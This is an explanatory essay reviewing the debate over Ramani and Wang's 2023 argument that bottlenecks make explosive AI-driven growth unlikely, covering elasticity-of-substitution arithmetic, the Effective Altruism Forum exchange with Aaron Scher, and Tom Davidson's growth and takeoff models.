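# Responses from explosive-growth proponents to Arjun Ramani and Zhengdong Wang's essay on transformative AI

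## What the 2023 essay argued about bottlenecks and growth

Economists and AI researchers disagree about how much artificial intelligence will speed up economic growth. Some expect explosive growth, in which the world economy grows by about 30% a year or more, roughly ten times its recent rate, and doubles in under three years. Others expect AI to be like electricity or the internet, greatly changing how people live but barely changing the growth rate.

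On 26 June 2023, the online magazine The Gradient published *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, in which Arjun Ramani, then a business and economics correspondent at The Economist, and Zhengdong Wang, a research engineer at Google DeepMind, made the case for slower growth. Some people who expect much faster growth replied directly on the Effective Altruism Forum. Others addressed the same question in their own work. The researcher Tom Davidson had published most of his before the essay came out, and Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the arguments for explosive growth in 2023.

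Ramani and Wang start from the historical record. Income per person in the world's frontier economy has never had a trend growth rate above 3% a year, even through the arrival of steam engines, electricity, modern medicine and computers. They take this as a baseline and want strong evidence before anyone expects something hugely different. Charles Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) puts US growth at roughly 2% a year for 150 years. In a talk at Stanford in May 2026, Jones raised the gloomier possibility that those inventions only kept growth from slowing, and that AI is the next one needed to do so. But Ramani and Wang themselves point out that growth was once close to zero, so the trend has shifted upward before and could do so again.

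Ramani and Wang define transformative AI by its observed effect on the economy. Many AI laboratories aim for a system that matches people at all economically valuable tasks, but Ramani and Wang distrust any fixed list of tasks because real-world impact may depend on tasks nobody thought to list. Productivity growth includes the effects of those tasks without anyone having to identify them. Under this definition, an AI could astonish everyone who uses it and still not count as transformative until growth rises well above its historical rate, so someone can forecast such an AI without disagreeing with them.

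Ramani and Wang write that neither they nor the growth literature can rule out explosive growth, and that they want to "simply temper your expectations".

### How a hundredfold gain becomes a doubling

The mechanism behind the essay is the Baumol effect, which the economist William Baumol described in the 1960s. Baumol and William Bowen's example was a Schubert string quartet, which takes as many players and as many minutes to perform now as it did when Schubert wrote it. As other industries become more productive, wages rise across the economy, including for the musicians, whose productivity hasn't changed. Concerts therefore become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. If people still want concerts, they spend a growing share of their income on them, and overall economic growth increasingly depends on industries whose productivity hardly improves. Ramani and Wang, following a book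 by Eric Helland and Alex Tabarrok, see the effect in how televisions and food became cheap while healthcare and education took a larger share of income.

Ramani and Wang illustrate the effect of AI with an imagined economy that has two products, think-pieces and buildings. AI makes writing 100 times faster but does nothing for construction. Think-pieces are a poor substitute for buildings, so people still want buildings, and the economy may only double in size. Ramani and Wang give no parameters for this example, and they say in a footnote that the exact numbers depend on how demand responds to prices and incomes.

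The doubling can be reproduced with an economy of 100 workers, 50 writing and 50 building, who each make one unit a year for customers who want exactly one think-piece per building. At first, the economy makes 50 pairs a year. If AI lets each writer produce 100 think-pieces a year, one writer is enough, and the other 49 can become builders. The economy then makes 99 pairs, 1.98 times as many as before. Even infinitely fast writing would only double output. The gain comes entirely from people changing jobs. If writers could not become builders, the economy would still make 50 pairs, because customers would not want the extra think-pieces without more buildings.

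All of this depends on customers wanting the products in fixed proportions. Economists describe such preferences with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which the ratio of two quantities changes when their relative price changes by 1%. At zero, people want the products in fixed proportions whatever the price. At one, they buy just enough more of whatever gets cheaper to keep each product's share of spending constant. Above one, they spend a larger share on the product that gets cheaper. If the two sectors start out equal and workers can move between them, the gain from making writing 100 times faster is [(1 + 100^(σ−1)) / 2]^(1/(σ−1)), where σ is the elasticity. The formula is undefined at σ = 1, but its limit there is the square root of 100, or 10.

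| Elasticity of substitution | Gain if writing is 100 times faster | Gain if writing is infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| 0.3 | 2.5 times | 2.7 times |
| 0.5 | 3.3 times | 4 times |
| 1 | 10 times | no limit |
| 2 | 50.5 times | no limit |

Output has a ceiling, however good the AI becomes, only if the elasticity of substitution is below one. The essay's toy example is arithmetically correct for an economy with an elasticity near zero, but how well it applies to the real economy depends on the actual elasticity, which Ramani and Wang never give.

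In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti use an elasticity of 0.3 between the tasks that make up production. They base this partly on studies of how easily machines replace labour, which almost always find values below one and average 0.3 in one review. They also note that the share of US business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently, even though a chip now holds some 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. With an elasticity above one, that share should have risen. The computer evidence is more relevant to the essay's argument because it covers an improvement far larger than a hundredfold.

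With that elasticity, Jones and Tonetti calculate that infinite productivity in all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of GDP, would raise output by only 18%. The figure is low partly because they hold everything else fixed, including which tasks people work on. The gain would be larger if the displaced workers moved into the remaining tasks, as it was for the writers.

### Bottlenecks in research

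Slow sectors would matter less if AI sped up invention, because new ideas can raise productivity anywhere, including in construction. Ramani and Wang reply that research has bottlenecks too. They describe a project with two steps, summarising papers and pipetting fluids into test tubes. Even if a machine summarises instantly, a person still has to do the pipetting, and the next paper has to wait until that is done.

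*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a 2019 chapter by Aghion, Jones and Jones that Ramani and Wang quote at length, gives the formal version of the argument. It models research as a large collection of tasks with an elasticity of substitution below one. If machines take over some of these tasks and automation then stops, machines keep multiplying while researchers don't, so researchers become the scarce input and limit the pace of research. The economy gets a one-time lift, but its long-run growth rate doesn't change. If machines instead take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, the same researchers concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, and growth settles at a higher but steady rate.

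Full automation is different because machines produce ideas, ideas make the economy richer, and a richer economy builds more machines. If existing ideas also help produce new ones, output in the equations becomes infinite in finite time.

In *What if we could automate invention?*, Matt Clancy illustrates this with numbers. He measures progress in steps, each of which takes twice as many hours of inventors' work as the one before. If the number of inventors grows by 0.7% a year, each step takes a century. If machines also take over 2.3% of the remaining tasks each year, the labour available for each task that still needs people grows by 3% a year. It then doubles about every 23 years, which is how long each step takes. After a century machines do 90% of the tasks, but a step still takes 23 years. If machines did every task, successive steps could take a century, 20 years, four years and then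 less than one.

Clancy concludes from this that if we cannot automate everything, "we get no acceleration at all", a line Ramani and Wang borrow. The line is true but misleading about how fast progress would be. In Clancy's example, steady automation makes progress more than four times as fast as it would be with no automation, though the pace doesn't keep increasing.

The result also needs every task to be essential, which Clancy calls probably the most critical assumption. If scientists could make as many discoveries with far fewer experiments and far more data analysis, automating the analysis would have much the same effect as automating everything. Clancy thinks the assumption probably holds for a large subset of research tasks. Aghion and colleagues, whose chapter supplies the essay's best argument, also describe ways to reach the explosive growth that Ramani and Wang think unlikely.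 For example, if the assumption fails because the elasticity is exactly one, growth can explode while people still do part of the work, provided machines do enough of the rest.

Clancy's example also has automation moving at a constant pace. Jones and Tonetti drop that assumption and let new ideas speed up automation, which then produces more ideas. Growth accelerates in their simulations, contrary to "no acceleration at all", and Jones co-wrote the 2019 chapter. If AI continues past patterns, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, incomes explode, but not until around 2060. On these numbers, the disagreement with people who expect explosive growth is largely about when it would happen and whether machines will ever be able to do the last few tasks.

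### The list of hurdles

Ramani and Wang reasoned that any essential task can hold up the rest, so most of their 2023 essay lists tasks that are hard to automate. On the technical side, they wrote that robots lagged far behind language models, that high-quality text for training might run out by 2026, and that another tenfold increase in computing would cost hundreds of billions of dollars more. They also noted that much expertise is tacit, so machines cannot learn it from the internet. On the social side, London Underground drivers earned close to twice the national median, although technology that could replace at least part of their work had existed for decades. Regulation and slow physical processes were obstacles in housing, energy, transport and healthcare, which made up over a third of US GDP. And even if machines could produce everything, people may value some things because other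 people make them. Teaching, art and care would then command a growing "human premium" and weigh on growth, like the quartet in Baumol's example. Ramani and Wang argued that the hurdles should be considered together, since clearing most of them may not be enough.

Some parts of the list have held up better than others. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, and the essay cites record radiology job postings against that forecast. By 2026, according to Jones, there were more radiologists than before and they earned more, because the job involves much more than reading scans. But Jones also reports that an AI model now outperforms every human on a two-hour coding exam at the AI company Anthropic, which is relevant to how soon machines might do AI research.

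Ramani and Wang also write that "Markets agree," citing January 2023 work by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish on real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. People who expect to be far richer soon have little reason to save, and people who expect to die soon have even less, so either belief should make lenders scarce and push rates up. In the simplest version of the theory, real rates would rise from 3% to 31% if people were certain that growth would jump from 2% to 30%. The 30-year real rate in the United States was 1.6% at the end of 2022. Chow and colleagues left open whether transformative AI is far off or investors have mispriced it, and Ramani and Wang take the first view.

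Later work has made low interest rates harder to interpret. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, looked at US government bonds around 30 major AI releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell around the releases, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and the falls clustered around releases that forecasters took as good news for AI progress. Investors do seem to care about AI, but under the simple theory, the falling yields would mean they expected slower growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome. Yields could also fall for other reasons. In a model by Caleb Maresca, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the risk-free rate falls to near zero. As Andrews and Farboodi explain the idea, good news about AI may enrich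 people who own risky assets and leave the buyers of safe bonds expecting to consume less. If that is even partly right, it was premature to conclude from low rates that "markets agree."

### The reply the authors expected

The most common reply Ramani and Wang had heard was that AI research could soon be automated, and that AI would then improve explosively and become intelligent enough to overcome the other obstacles. They call this "a narrow path to tread". They argue that many of the same obstacles make AI research hard to automate, and that even very intelligent machines would not be enough to automate all of research and development, let alone the economy.

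The point about AI research applies to some hurdles more than others. AI research doesn't need laboratory equipment such as pipettes, but it does need chips, electricity and, at least in 2023, many people to label data. The point about the wider economy is harder to rebut, and Aghion and colleagues show what it depends on. They consider an economy with cognitive and physical tasks, in which an AI can improve its own cognition without limit. If physical tasks are essential, this may directly raise output only modestly. Growth explodes if the AI can also speed up invention for physical tasks, but it may not if nature limits how much those tasks can improve. Computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, while power plants have improved modestly and are limited by the laws of thermodynamics.

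In their first footnote, Ramani and Wang point readers to an exchange between Davidson and Benjamin Jones, another of the 2019 chapter's authors, and call it "probably the best countercase to our arguments".

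## The debate on the Effective Altruism Forum and the authors' answers

The people who answered the essay directly argued mostly about AI itself, rather than about growth models as Davidson and Benjamin Jones had. On 28 June 2023, two days after the essay came out, David Mathers (2023) posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good. In the title, Mathers called the essay an "interesting shallow round-up" of reasons to doubt that transformative AI or explosive growth is near. In the post, Mathers found it "pretty shallow" but thought most of its arguments were worth thinking through. Ramani joked that Mathers's title was better than theirs and asked Mathers to paste in the full text. He wrote nothing else in the thread, so the replies to critics are all Wang's, though Wang usually wrote "we".

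Aaron Scher posted the main critique the next day, as rough notes made while reading. Scher admitted not knowing enough about the history of economic growth to judge the essay's 3% baseline, and thought its section on social and economic hurdles was probably right. Scher's one doubt about that section was that countries might relax their rules to attract AI business, as some do to attract medical tourists. Scher objected mostly to what the essay said about AI.

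### What ten times more computing would cost

Ramani and Wang wrote that another tenfold increase in computing would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, a figure from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. Scher called the claim "straightforwardly false". According to Epoch's database, GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations (single additions or multiplications) to train. The biggest training runs at the time cost tens of millions of dollars. A table in their own essay listed a run of 1.3 × 10^28 operations, about 600 times as many as GPT-4's, at $28 billion. At that price per operation, a run ten times the size of GPT-4's would cost about $450 million.

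Wang replied that SemiAnalysis had assumed a run lasting three months instead of two years. That probably explains the gap. A run that finishes in an eighth of the time needs eight times as many chips, so if the chips for a two-year run cost roughly $28 billion, the chips for a three-month run would cost about $224 billion. But this would be the price of a run 600 times larger than GPT-4's, and Scher was right about the next tenfold increase.

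Wang didn't want to "haggle over the exact scale". He argued that even with a hundred times more computing, progress would still need regular scientific breakthroughs, and nobody could be sure that bigger models would suddenly gain the abilities that fast growth requires. This is a better argument than the one about cost, but it addresses a different question, which is whether larger models would be enough once we grant that labs can afford them.

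On 7 July, Erich Grunewald added that the SemiAnalysis figure assumed Nvidia's A100 chip, which a better one had already replaced. Computing per dollar was doubling about every two years, and Grunewald expected at least another tenfold improvement within a decade. But buyers may not see all of that saving. In his newsletter in 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark discussed the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's argument that computing could become more than ten times as expensive in the coming years. The price of using chips can rise even as they improve, if AI becomes useful enough that everyone wants more of it.

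The best models have needed less extra computing than either side of the forum debate might have guessed. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, less than five times the estimate for GPT-4. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, added that outsiders had usually overestimated how much computing went into Claude. The GPT-4 figure is also an outside estimate, so the comparison is rough.

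### Algorithms or scale

Scher also complained that the essay left out how fast algorithms improve. Better algorithms let a lab reach the same performance with less computing power, and Epoch had tried to measure the rate of improvement. Wang answered that Epoch's measurements came from image recognition and were a poor guide to progress in controlling robots or even in language. He half-joked that there had been "little algorithmic progress" in language models, "just scale".

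His more serious point was that AI does well when researchers can measure what they want, such as beating a world champion or predicting the shape of a protein, but nobody knows exactly what to measure for really powerful AI. Wang also argued that existing benchmarks stop being informative as scores rise, and he doubted that an image classifier scoring 91.1% was really any better than one scoring 91.0%. He didn't dismiss algorithmic progress, but he thought it depended on human breakthroughs that arrive at the speed of human research.

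Later evidence on algorithmic progress undercuts the joke about scale. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. If that rate had held from the forum debate until December 2026, algorithms would now be more than 400 times as efficient. Kaplan likewise wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in what models can do.

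Part of the improvement comes from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from what succeeds. The first stage, pretraining, teaches a model to predict text, and "loss" measures how badly it does so. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on Kaplan's article, these are the figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
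|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 are equally good at predicting text, but o1 scores far higher on the index. GPT-4.5 predicts text best of the four OpenAI models but scores below both o1 and o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show a smaller version of the same pattern. Their losses are almost identical, but their scores rise from 130 to 133 to 140.

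Scale still matters, because reinforcement learning also uses computing and researchers need it to test new algorithms. Kaplan calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. But as Scher complained, the essay discussed the limits of scaling at length and hardly considered how much more the same computing might achieve.

Wang's point about human research speed was stronger, though it may not stay true. Grunewald had expected breakthroughs to continue as long as a growing number of people, and later possibly AIs, looked for them. AI now does some of this research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) credits AI with most of a recent doubling in how fast Anthropic's models improve on well-specified tasks.

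### Whether AI can replace human feedback

AI companies pay people to write examples and rate answers, and train models on the results. Ramani and Wang treated this as a limit on AI development. One engineer had reportedly bought examples of Socratic dialogues for up to $300 each. They also cited Constitutional AI, an Anthropic method whose inventors said they wanted to make human supervision more effective, not remove it.

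Scher thought Ramani and Wang had misunderstood Constitutional AI, in which a model rates answers against written principles so that people don't have to rate each one. Scher argued that its purpose was to get good training data with much less human work, whatever its developers said about keeping humans involved. People might always contribute something, but their share would fall.

Wang replied that "the important step is going from one to zero, not n to one". In his view, as long as a process needs even one person, that person can hold it up. He doubted that safety researchers would hand over the last step to AI when the stakes were high, such as when judging AI debates. In this proposed safety method, two AIs argue opposite sides of a question and a human decides who is right.

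Scher agreed that handing this over seemed bad but expected it to happen anyway. The original proposal for AI debates included a way to do it. Developers would train a model to predict human verdicts, let it judge most debates, and check its verdicts against human ones in some. The model could be weaker than the debaters because judging a debate should be easier than taking part in one.

Going from one to zero matters for whether AI progress can accelerate without limit, but it matters less over any particular decade. If a stage of training needs 100 hours of human judgement and AI does 99 of them, the same people can support 100 times as much training, even though they are still essential. Wang's slogan leaves out that gain, just as "no acceleration at all" left out the much faster progress in Clancy's example.

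The two also disagreed about whether data written by AI was good enough to train better AI. Scher was surprised by how well it already worked and thought it more likely than not that this would continue for at least two years. Wang called it a wide open problem. He argued that if researchers knew exactly what made human data good, labs wouldn't keep hiring more contractors to produce it in fields such as programming. He suggested testing the idea by training a tiny language model on a small dataset, having it double the dataset with its own writing, and seeing whether the next model improves or stalls.

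That experiment leaves out checking the model's work, which has since become important. A program can test whether code runs or whether the answer to a maths problem is correct, so a model can learn from its successful attempts without a person rating any of them. In his *2024 letter* (2024), one of his annual essays on AI, Wang wrote that effective research needs fast evaluations, by which he meant automated ones, because human judgement is too slow for everyday experiments.

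Wang's prediction has held up better where the stakes are high. Kaplan wrote that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", meaning AI that builds better AI with nobody in control. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, also from 2026, Anthropic proposed to report how much of its AI research its AI agents do and how well it oversees them. So safety researchers want to keep people involved. But they would have less reason to worry about losing human judgement if it still limited the pace by itself.

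Scher and Wang had a smaller disagreement about expert knowledge. Ramani and Wang kept finding questions that the internet couldn't answer but some expert could. Scher wondered whether the answers were just hard to find, and suggested that by 2025 a language model with a search engine might be about as useful as a panel of experts. Wang replied that experts are too busy to write down everything they know, and that some, like the basketball player LeBron James, couldn't explain what they know. He added that experts might share less in future if they expected an AI company to take whatever they published. A search engine solves none of these problems, although an AI that learns by practice might learn skills that experts can't explain.

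### Possible hurdles and necessary ones

Scher's most general criticism was that the essay shifted between two claims. The first, which is easier to defend, is that several hurdles might exist and nobody has enough evidence to rule them out. The second is that each hurdle alone would prevent transformative AI, so AI has to clear them all. Scher assumed that the authors hadn't intended the shift.

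Ramani and Wang list open problems in AI research, including learning cause and effect and acting through a body. They say that AI may not need to solve some or even all of them, but that nobody can definitively dismiss them, "thus adding to our bottlenecks". If AI may not need to solve these problems, however, they are only possible bottlenecks.

Wang defended the argument, saying that any valid hurdle could hold up growth unless it was the same problem as another hurdle, and he agreed that some might overlap. The essay had also given examples of promising inventions that disappointed because they never cleared every obstacle. Nuclear power's share of the world's energy, for example, has barely changed since the 1990s, despite a hope in 1954 that it would make electricity "too cheap to meter".

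The strength of Wang's argument depends on how much the hurdles overlap. Suppose there are eight, each with a one-in-five chance of blocking explosive growth for decades. The chance that at least one does so is 83% if they are independent, but 20% if they all depend on the same underlying problem. Wang is right that uncertain hurdles can add up to a strong case, but he would need to show that they are fairly independent and that each has a reasonable chance of being essential.

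Some items on the list pass that test more easily than others. If robots can't do physical work, it's hard to see how construction could speed up enormously. The essay also mentions that a neuroscientist lost a bet that science would explain within 25 years how the brain produces consciousness. It's much less clear why automating an economy would require that explanation, since engineers built useful steam engines before physicists worked out thermodynamics.

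### Danger without growth

Ramani and Wang had concluded that an uncontrollable AI that threatened humanity "must clear the same difficult hurdles an economic transformation must". They therefore thought the most pressing harms were those that already existed or were likely soon, such as bias and misuse.

Scher disagreed, mainly because the social and economic hurdles to growth might not prevent a catastrophe. Regulation can keep AI out of hospitals and building sites, and train drivers can resist automation, but a terrorist doesn't need a growing economy to make a biological weapon with AI. Scher also noted that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known AI safety researcher, makes a similar argument about obstacles to economic growth but still thinks AI is likely to cause a catastrophe soon.

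Scher granted part of the point, reasoning that an AI that could threaten humanity could probably also transform the economy, so technical hurdles would delay both. Wang didn't respond to this part of the critique.

Bottlenecks are a weaker argument against danger from AI than against explosive growth. An economy needs food, housing, energy and transport at the same time, but someone trying to cause a disaster needs only one plan to work. Each plan has its own bottlenecks. Making a biological weapon, for example, takes laboratory skills that may be as hard to write down as a chef's. But an attacker can choose the plan with the easiest bottlenecks, so slow economic growth is weak evidence that AI is safe.

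### What the authors thought later

Ramani and Wang appeared together on The Gradient's podcast in September 2023. By the end of 2024, Wang had become much more optimistic about AI. In his *2024 letter*, he predicted that AI would pass every test that people can state, run quickly and score clearly. He expected proofs of open theorems and dexterous robots "very soon", though he had previously been unsure that he would live to see them. The essay had described robotics as one of the main hurdles. Wang also thought that people had greatly exaggerated the shortage of training data, another of the essay's hurdles, and noted that self-driving cars had taken off. The essay had cited a review of 31 industry predictions about self-driving, 27 of which could already be judged, and all 27 were wrong.

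Wang still believed in bottlenecks, but he now saw them in whatever people can't turn into a test, a point he had also made to Scher about benchmarks. He expected AI to master RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks such as making code run faster, but he saw no way to write a test for the insight that led Kaplan and other researchers to look for scaling laws in AI. He also doubted that AI would write classic novels, because readers take years to decide what counts as one, or that it would improve legal judgments much, because people don't trust each other's definitions of justice.

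How much this would slow growth depends on the example. Classic novels are a tiny part of the economy. Research insight matters far more, but a lab may not need to describe a good idea in advance if it can test thousands of ideas and see which work.

Wang seems to have moved towards that view. In a 2026 interview, summarised in Dialectic's *AI's Reluctant Believer*, he discussed a famous move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. The move looked like genius, but Wang suspects it would seem obvious to anyone who had examined millions of alternatives. He thinks brute-force search could produce similar results in office work and eventually in invention. If so, the last untestable step in research may be less of an obstacle than he thought in 2024, at least in fields where ideas can be tested with little time or money. Biology would still require physical experiments.

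Wang also said in the interview that he now thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever people can, will arrive in his lifetime, though he used to think it wouldn't. The change doesn't contradict the essay, which was about growth. He still thinks automating tasks doesn't automate a job. He argues that when a tool takes over the parts of a job that people can specify, the remaining parts become the job, including judgement and even how pleasant someone is to work with.

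Wang thanked Ramani for reading a draft of the 2024 letter, but that doesn't mean Ramani agreed with it or had changed his mind too. Ramani moved to India in 2023 to cover its economy, and is now studying technological change for a PhD in economics at MIT. In early 2025 he and Sun discussed cars as an analogy for AI's effects and the gains from trade with AGI, in *builders vs. prigs (ft. arjun ramani)*. His PD Soros fellowship profile, *About Arjun Ramani*, says his time in India gave him a "much deeper appreciation" of the social and institutional barriers that slow the adoption of technology. Those barriers were the part of the essay that Scher had thought was probably right.

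## Tom Davidson's growth and takeoff models

Davidson did not write his two main reports on this subject as replies to Ramani and Wang. His report on growth came out in June 2021, two years before their essay. He was already presenting a draft of his report on takeoff in March 2023, as GovAI's *Tom Davidson on What a Compute-centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* records, and the published version is dated 27 June 2023, a day after the essay. But Ramani and Wang do recommend, in their footnote, Davidson's discussion of the growth report with the economist Benjamin Jones as the opposing case. Davidson also studied the path that Ramani and Wang call narrow, in which AI automates research and the results then remove the other obstacles.

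### How growth could feed on itself

In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), Davidson tries to explain why economic growth sped up for thousands of years and then stopped speeding up. By his figures, the world economy's annual growth rate first exceeded 0.03% around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. He attributes the acceleration to a feedback loop in which new ideas raised output, more output could feed more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop broke around 1880, when people in rich countries began to have fewer children as they grew richer, so extra output no longer led to more people.

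One test of this story uses five regions that were cut off from one another about 10,000 years ago: Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. The economist Michael Kremer found that by 1500 the regions that had started with more people had better technology, in that order. Five regions is a small sample, though, and Eurasia probably also had better plants and animals to domesticate.

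AI could close the loop again. If machines could do any job, an economy could spend its output on more machines, which would produce more ideas and so still more output. Davidson's equations for this extend a model from the 2019 chapter by Aghion and colleagues. Leaving out labour and land, which don't grow in response to output, the equations are:

Ȧ = A^φ K^β (new ideas)

Y = A K^α (output)

K̇ = sY − δK (new machines)

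A is the level of technology, and Ȧ is how much it improves each year. K is capital, which covers machines of every kind, including AI, and K̇ is its yearly increase. Y is output, and people invest a share s of it in machines, while a share δ of the existing machines wears out. If capital rises by 1%, research output rises by β% and the output of goods and services by α%. φ describes how past discoveries affect new ones. When φ is below 1, each 1% improvement in technology takes more research than the one before.

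Growth accelerates if:

β / (1 − α) > 1 − φ

To see why, suppose technology improves by 1%. Output rises, and people invest some of the extra output in machines, which raises output again. Once this process settles, the economy has 1/(1 − α)% more machines, which do β/(1 − α)% more research. But the next 1% improvement is harder to find and takes (1 − φ)% more research. If the increase in research is larger than the increase required, the next improvement comes sooner than the last.

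Davidson uses a φ of −2, which means that each 1% improvement makes the next one 3% harder. He bases this value on Bloom and colleagues' study of 80 years of American research, and considers it cautious because other estimates are higher.

| Situation | α and β | Extra machines after a 1% improvement | Extra research | Extra research needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent economy | 0.4 | 1.7% | 0.67% | 3% |
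| Tipping point | 0.75 | 4% | 3% | 3% |
| Full automation | 0.9 | 10% | 9% | 3% |

The 0.4 is roughly the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. With full automation, they also receive labour's share, and the remaining 0.1 goes to land and natural resources. (Davidson's text has α + β = 0.9, but his answer of 9 only works if each is 0.9.) The same equations therefore give steady growth today and runaway growth under full automation, even though ideas keep getting harder to find. The model eventually reaches infinite output, which is impossible. Davidson replies that a model can be useful until physical limits take over.

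The result is much weaker if machines automate only research. If producing goods and services still requires people, growth keeps accelerating only when φ is above zero, and the American estimate is far below that. This supports Ramani and Wang, who doubted that automating research would be enough. Davidson answers that working out how to automate the rest of the economy is a kind of research, but this assumes the remaining jobs can be automated, which is the point in dispute. He also notes that φ seems to be about 0.8 for computer hardware and 0.85 for machine-learning software, so AI could improve very quickly even if the wider economy grows more slowly.

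Davidson's forecast was more cautious than his equations might suggest. He put the probability of explosive growth this century at more than 10%, combining a more than 30% chance that advanced enough AI would be developed in time with a more than one-in-three chance that it would then cause explosive growth. Elsewhere in the same report, he put the overall probability at about 30%. He thought it less likely than not that some bottleneck would prevent growth of 30% a year, but admitted spending "very little time" on that question.

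He also took seriously the lack of any sign of explosive growth in the economic data. The economist William Nordhaus had proposed seven tests for whether computing was pushing the United States towards it. Five suggested that it wasn't, and the other two suggested that it might happen around 2100. Davidson therefore thought explosive growth less likely before 2040, but he hardly changed his odds for the second half of the century. Ramani and Wang didn't rule out explosive growth, so the two sides were closer than the phrase "best countercase" suggests.

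### Benjamin Jones's objections

Benjamin Jones praised the growth report as balanced but thought growth of 30% a year was very unlikely. Davidson had argued that growth rose tenfold in the past, from 0.3% to 3%, so another tenfold rise was conceivable. Jones replied that the ratio depends heavily on the starting point. If ancient growth was really 0.03%, it has risen a hundredfold, and if it was zero, the ratio is infinite. He argued that history clearly shows growth can rise by about three percentage points, but that it has never risen by anything like 30.

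Davidson conceded that this weakened his argument, but he imagined an economist in 1600 reasoning the same way. Growth had only ever risen by 0.3 points, so a rise to 3% would have seemed absurd, yet it happened. The example is a good reason not to dismiss 30% growth out of hand, though, as Davidson said, it doesn't show that 30% is possible.

Benjamin Jones's main objection was about bottlenecks. In 2018, a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one combine harvester. But corn became so cheap that farming, once about half of the American economy, is now a couple of per cent of it. Jones expected the same to happen to whatever AI does well. Even full automation might not help much in some industries. Self-driving cars would replace drivers, but adding more of them wouldn't get anyone across town faster, and might make the traffic worse. Faster travel would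 require new inventions, which would require experiments. If an AI physicist needed a bigger particle collider to test its theories, it would have to wait for people to build one.

Davidson suggested that AI could make the world 100 times richer without radically new infrastructure, by giving everyone what people who spend $1 million a year already have. Jones pointed out that poor countries often fail to use existing technology because of corruption, conflict and weak property rights. Another problem is that rich people spend much of their money on large houses, good locations and other people's time, which Ramani and Wang would expect AI to have trouble multiplying.

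Jones calculated that if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks, income per person would rise by only 50%. Davidson calculated that it would quadruple. Their results differed because they made different assumptions about how well the output of some tasks can replace that of others. Davidson used a substitution parameter, ρ, of −½, which corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of two-thirds. Jones didn't give his elasticity, but his 50% figure implies one of about 0.37, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti later used.

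At 30% a year, the economy would use up Jones's gain in about 18 months and Davidson's in a little over five years. Both calculations assume that the half of the workforce displaced by AI doesn't move into the remaining tasks. If it did, both gains would double, and 30% growth could last about four years on Jones's assumption or eight on Davidson's. So explosive growth is possible despite bottlenecks, but they limit how long it can last unless AI keeps taking over new tasks. Davidson thought AI might do this by designing robots or finding ways to extend life. By the end of the exchange, Jones thought a decade of 30% growth was more plausible than a century of it, and Davidson agreed that longer periods were less likely.

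They also disagreed about politics. Jones expected pilots, lawyers and the owners of old equipment to resist being replaced, as such groups do even when growth is ordinary. Davidson accepted that this could cause long delays, but thought that if one region allowed automation and grew explosively, others would copy it or become a tiny part of the world economy. That would put much more pressure on governments than competition does now. London's Underground still has drivers, but the gains from automating trains are small compared with those of an economy doubling every three years.

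### From a fifth of mental work to all of it

How much bottlenecks matter also depends on how long AI can do only some tasks. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) asked how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. He weighted the tasks by their economic value in 2020, so automating well-paid work counts for more than automating badly paid work.

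Davidson measures progress in "effective compute", which combines the amount of computing used to train an AI with the quality of its algorithms. In his model, AI takes over easier tasks first and harder ones as effective compute grows. Suppose, for illustration, that AI needs 1,000 times more effective compute to do every task than to do a fifth of them. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the takeoff lasts three years. AI can shorten the takeoff by helping with research that improves chips and algorithms. Epoch AI programmed the full model, ran the simulations and published *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, which lets readers change the assumptions.

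According to *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a review by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, Davidson's central estimate was about three years, with clearly superhuman AI less than a year later. If that is right, a task that only people can do may hold up everything else, but not for long. Ramani and Wang's argument depends on the hardest tasks staying hard to automate for decades. Davidson's estimate is therefore a more direct challenge to the essay than his growth equations, which mostly describe what would happen after full automation.

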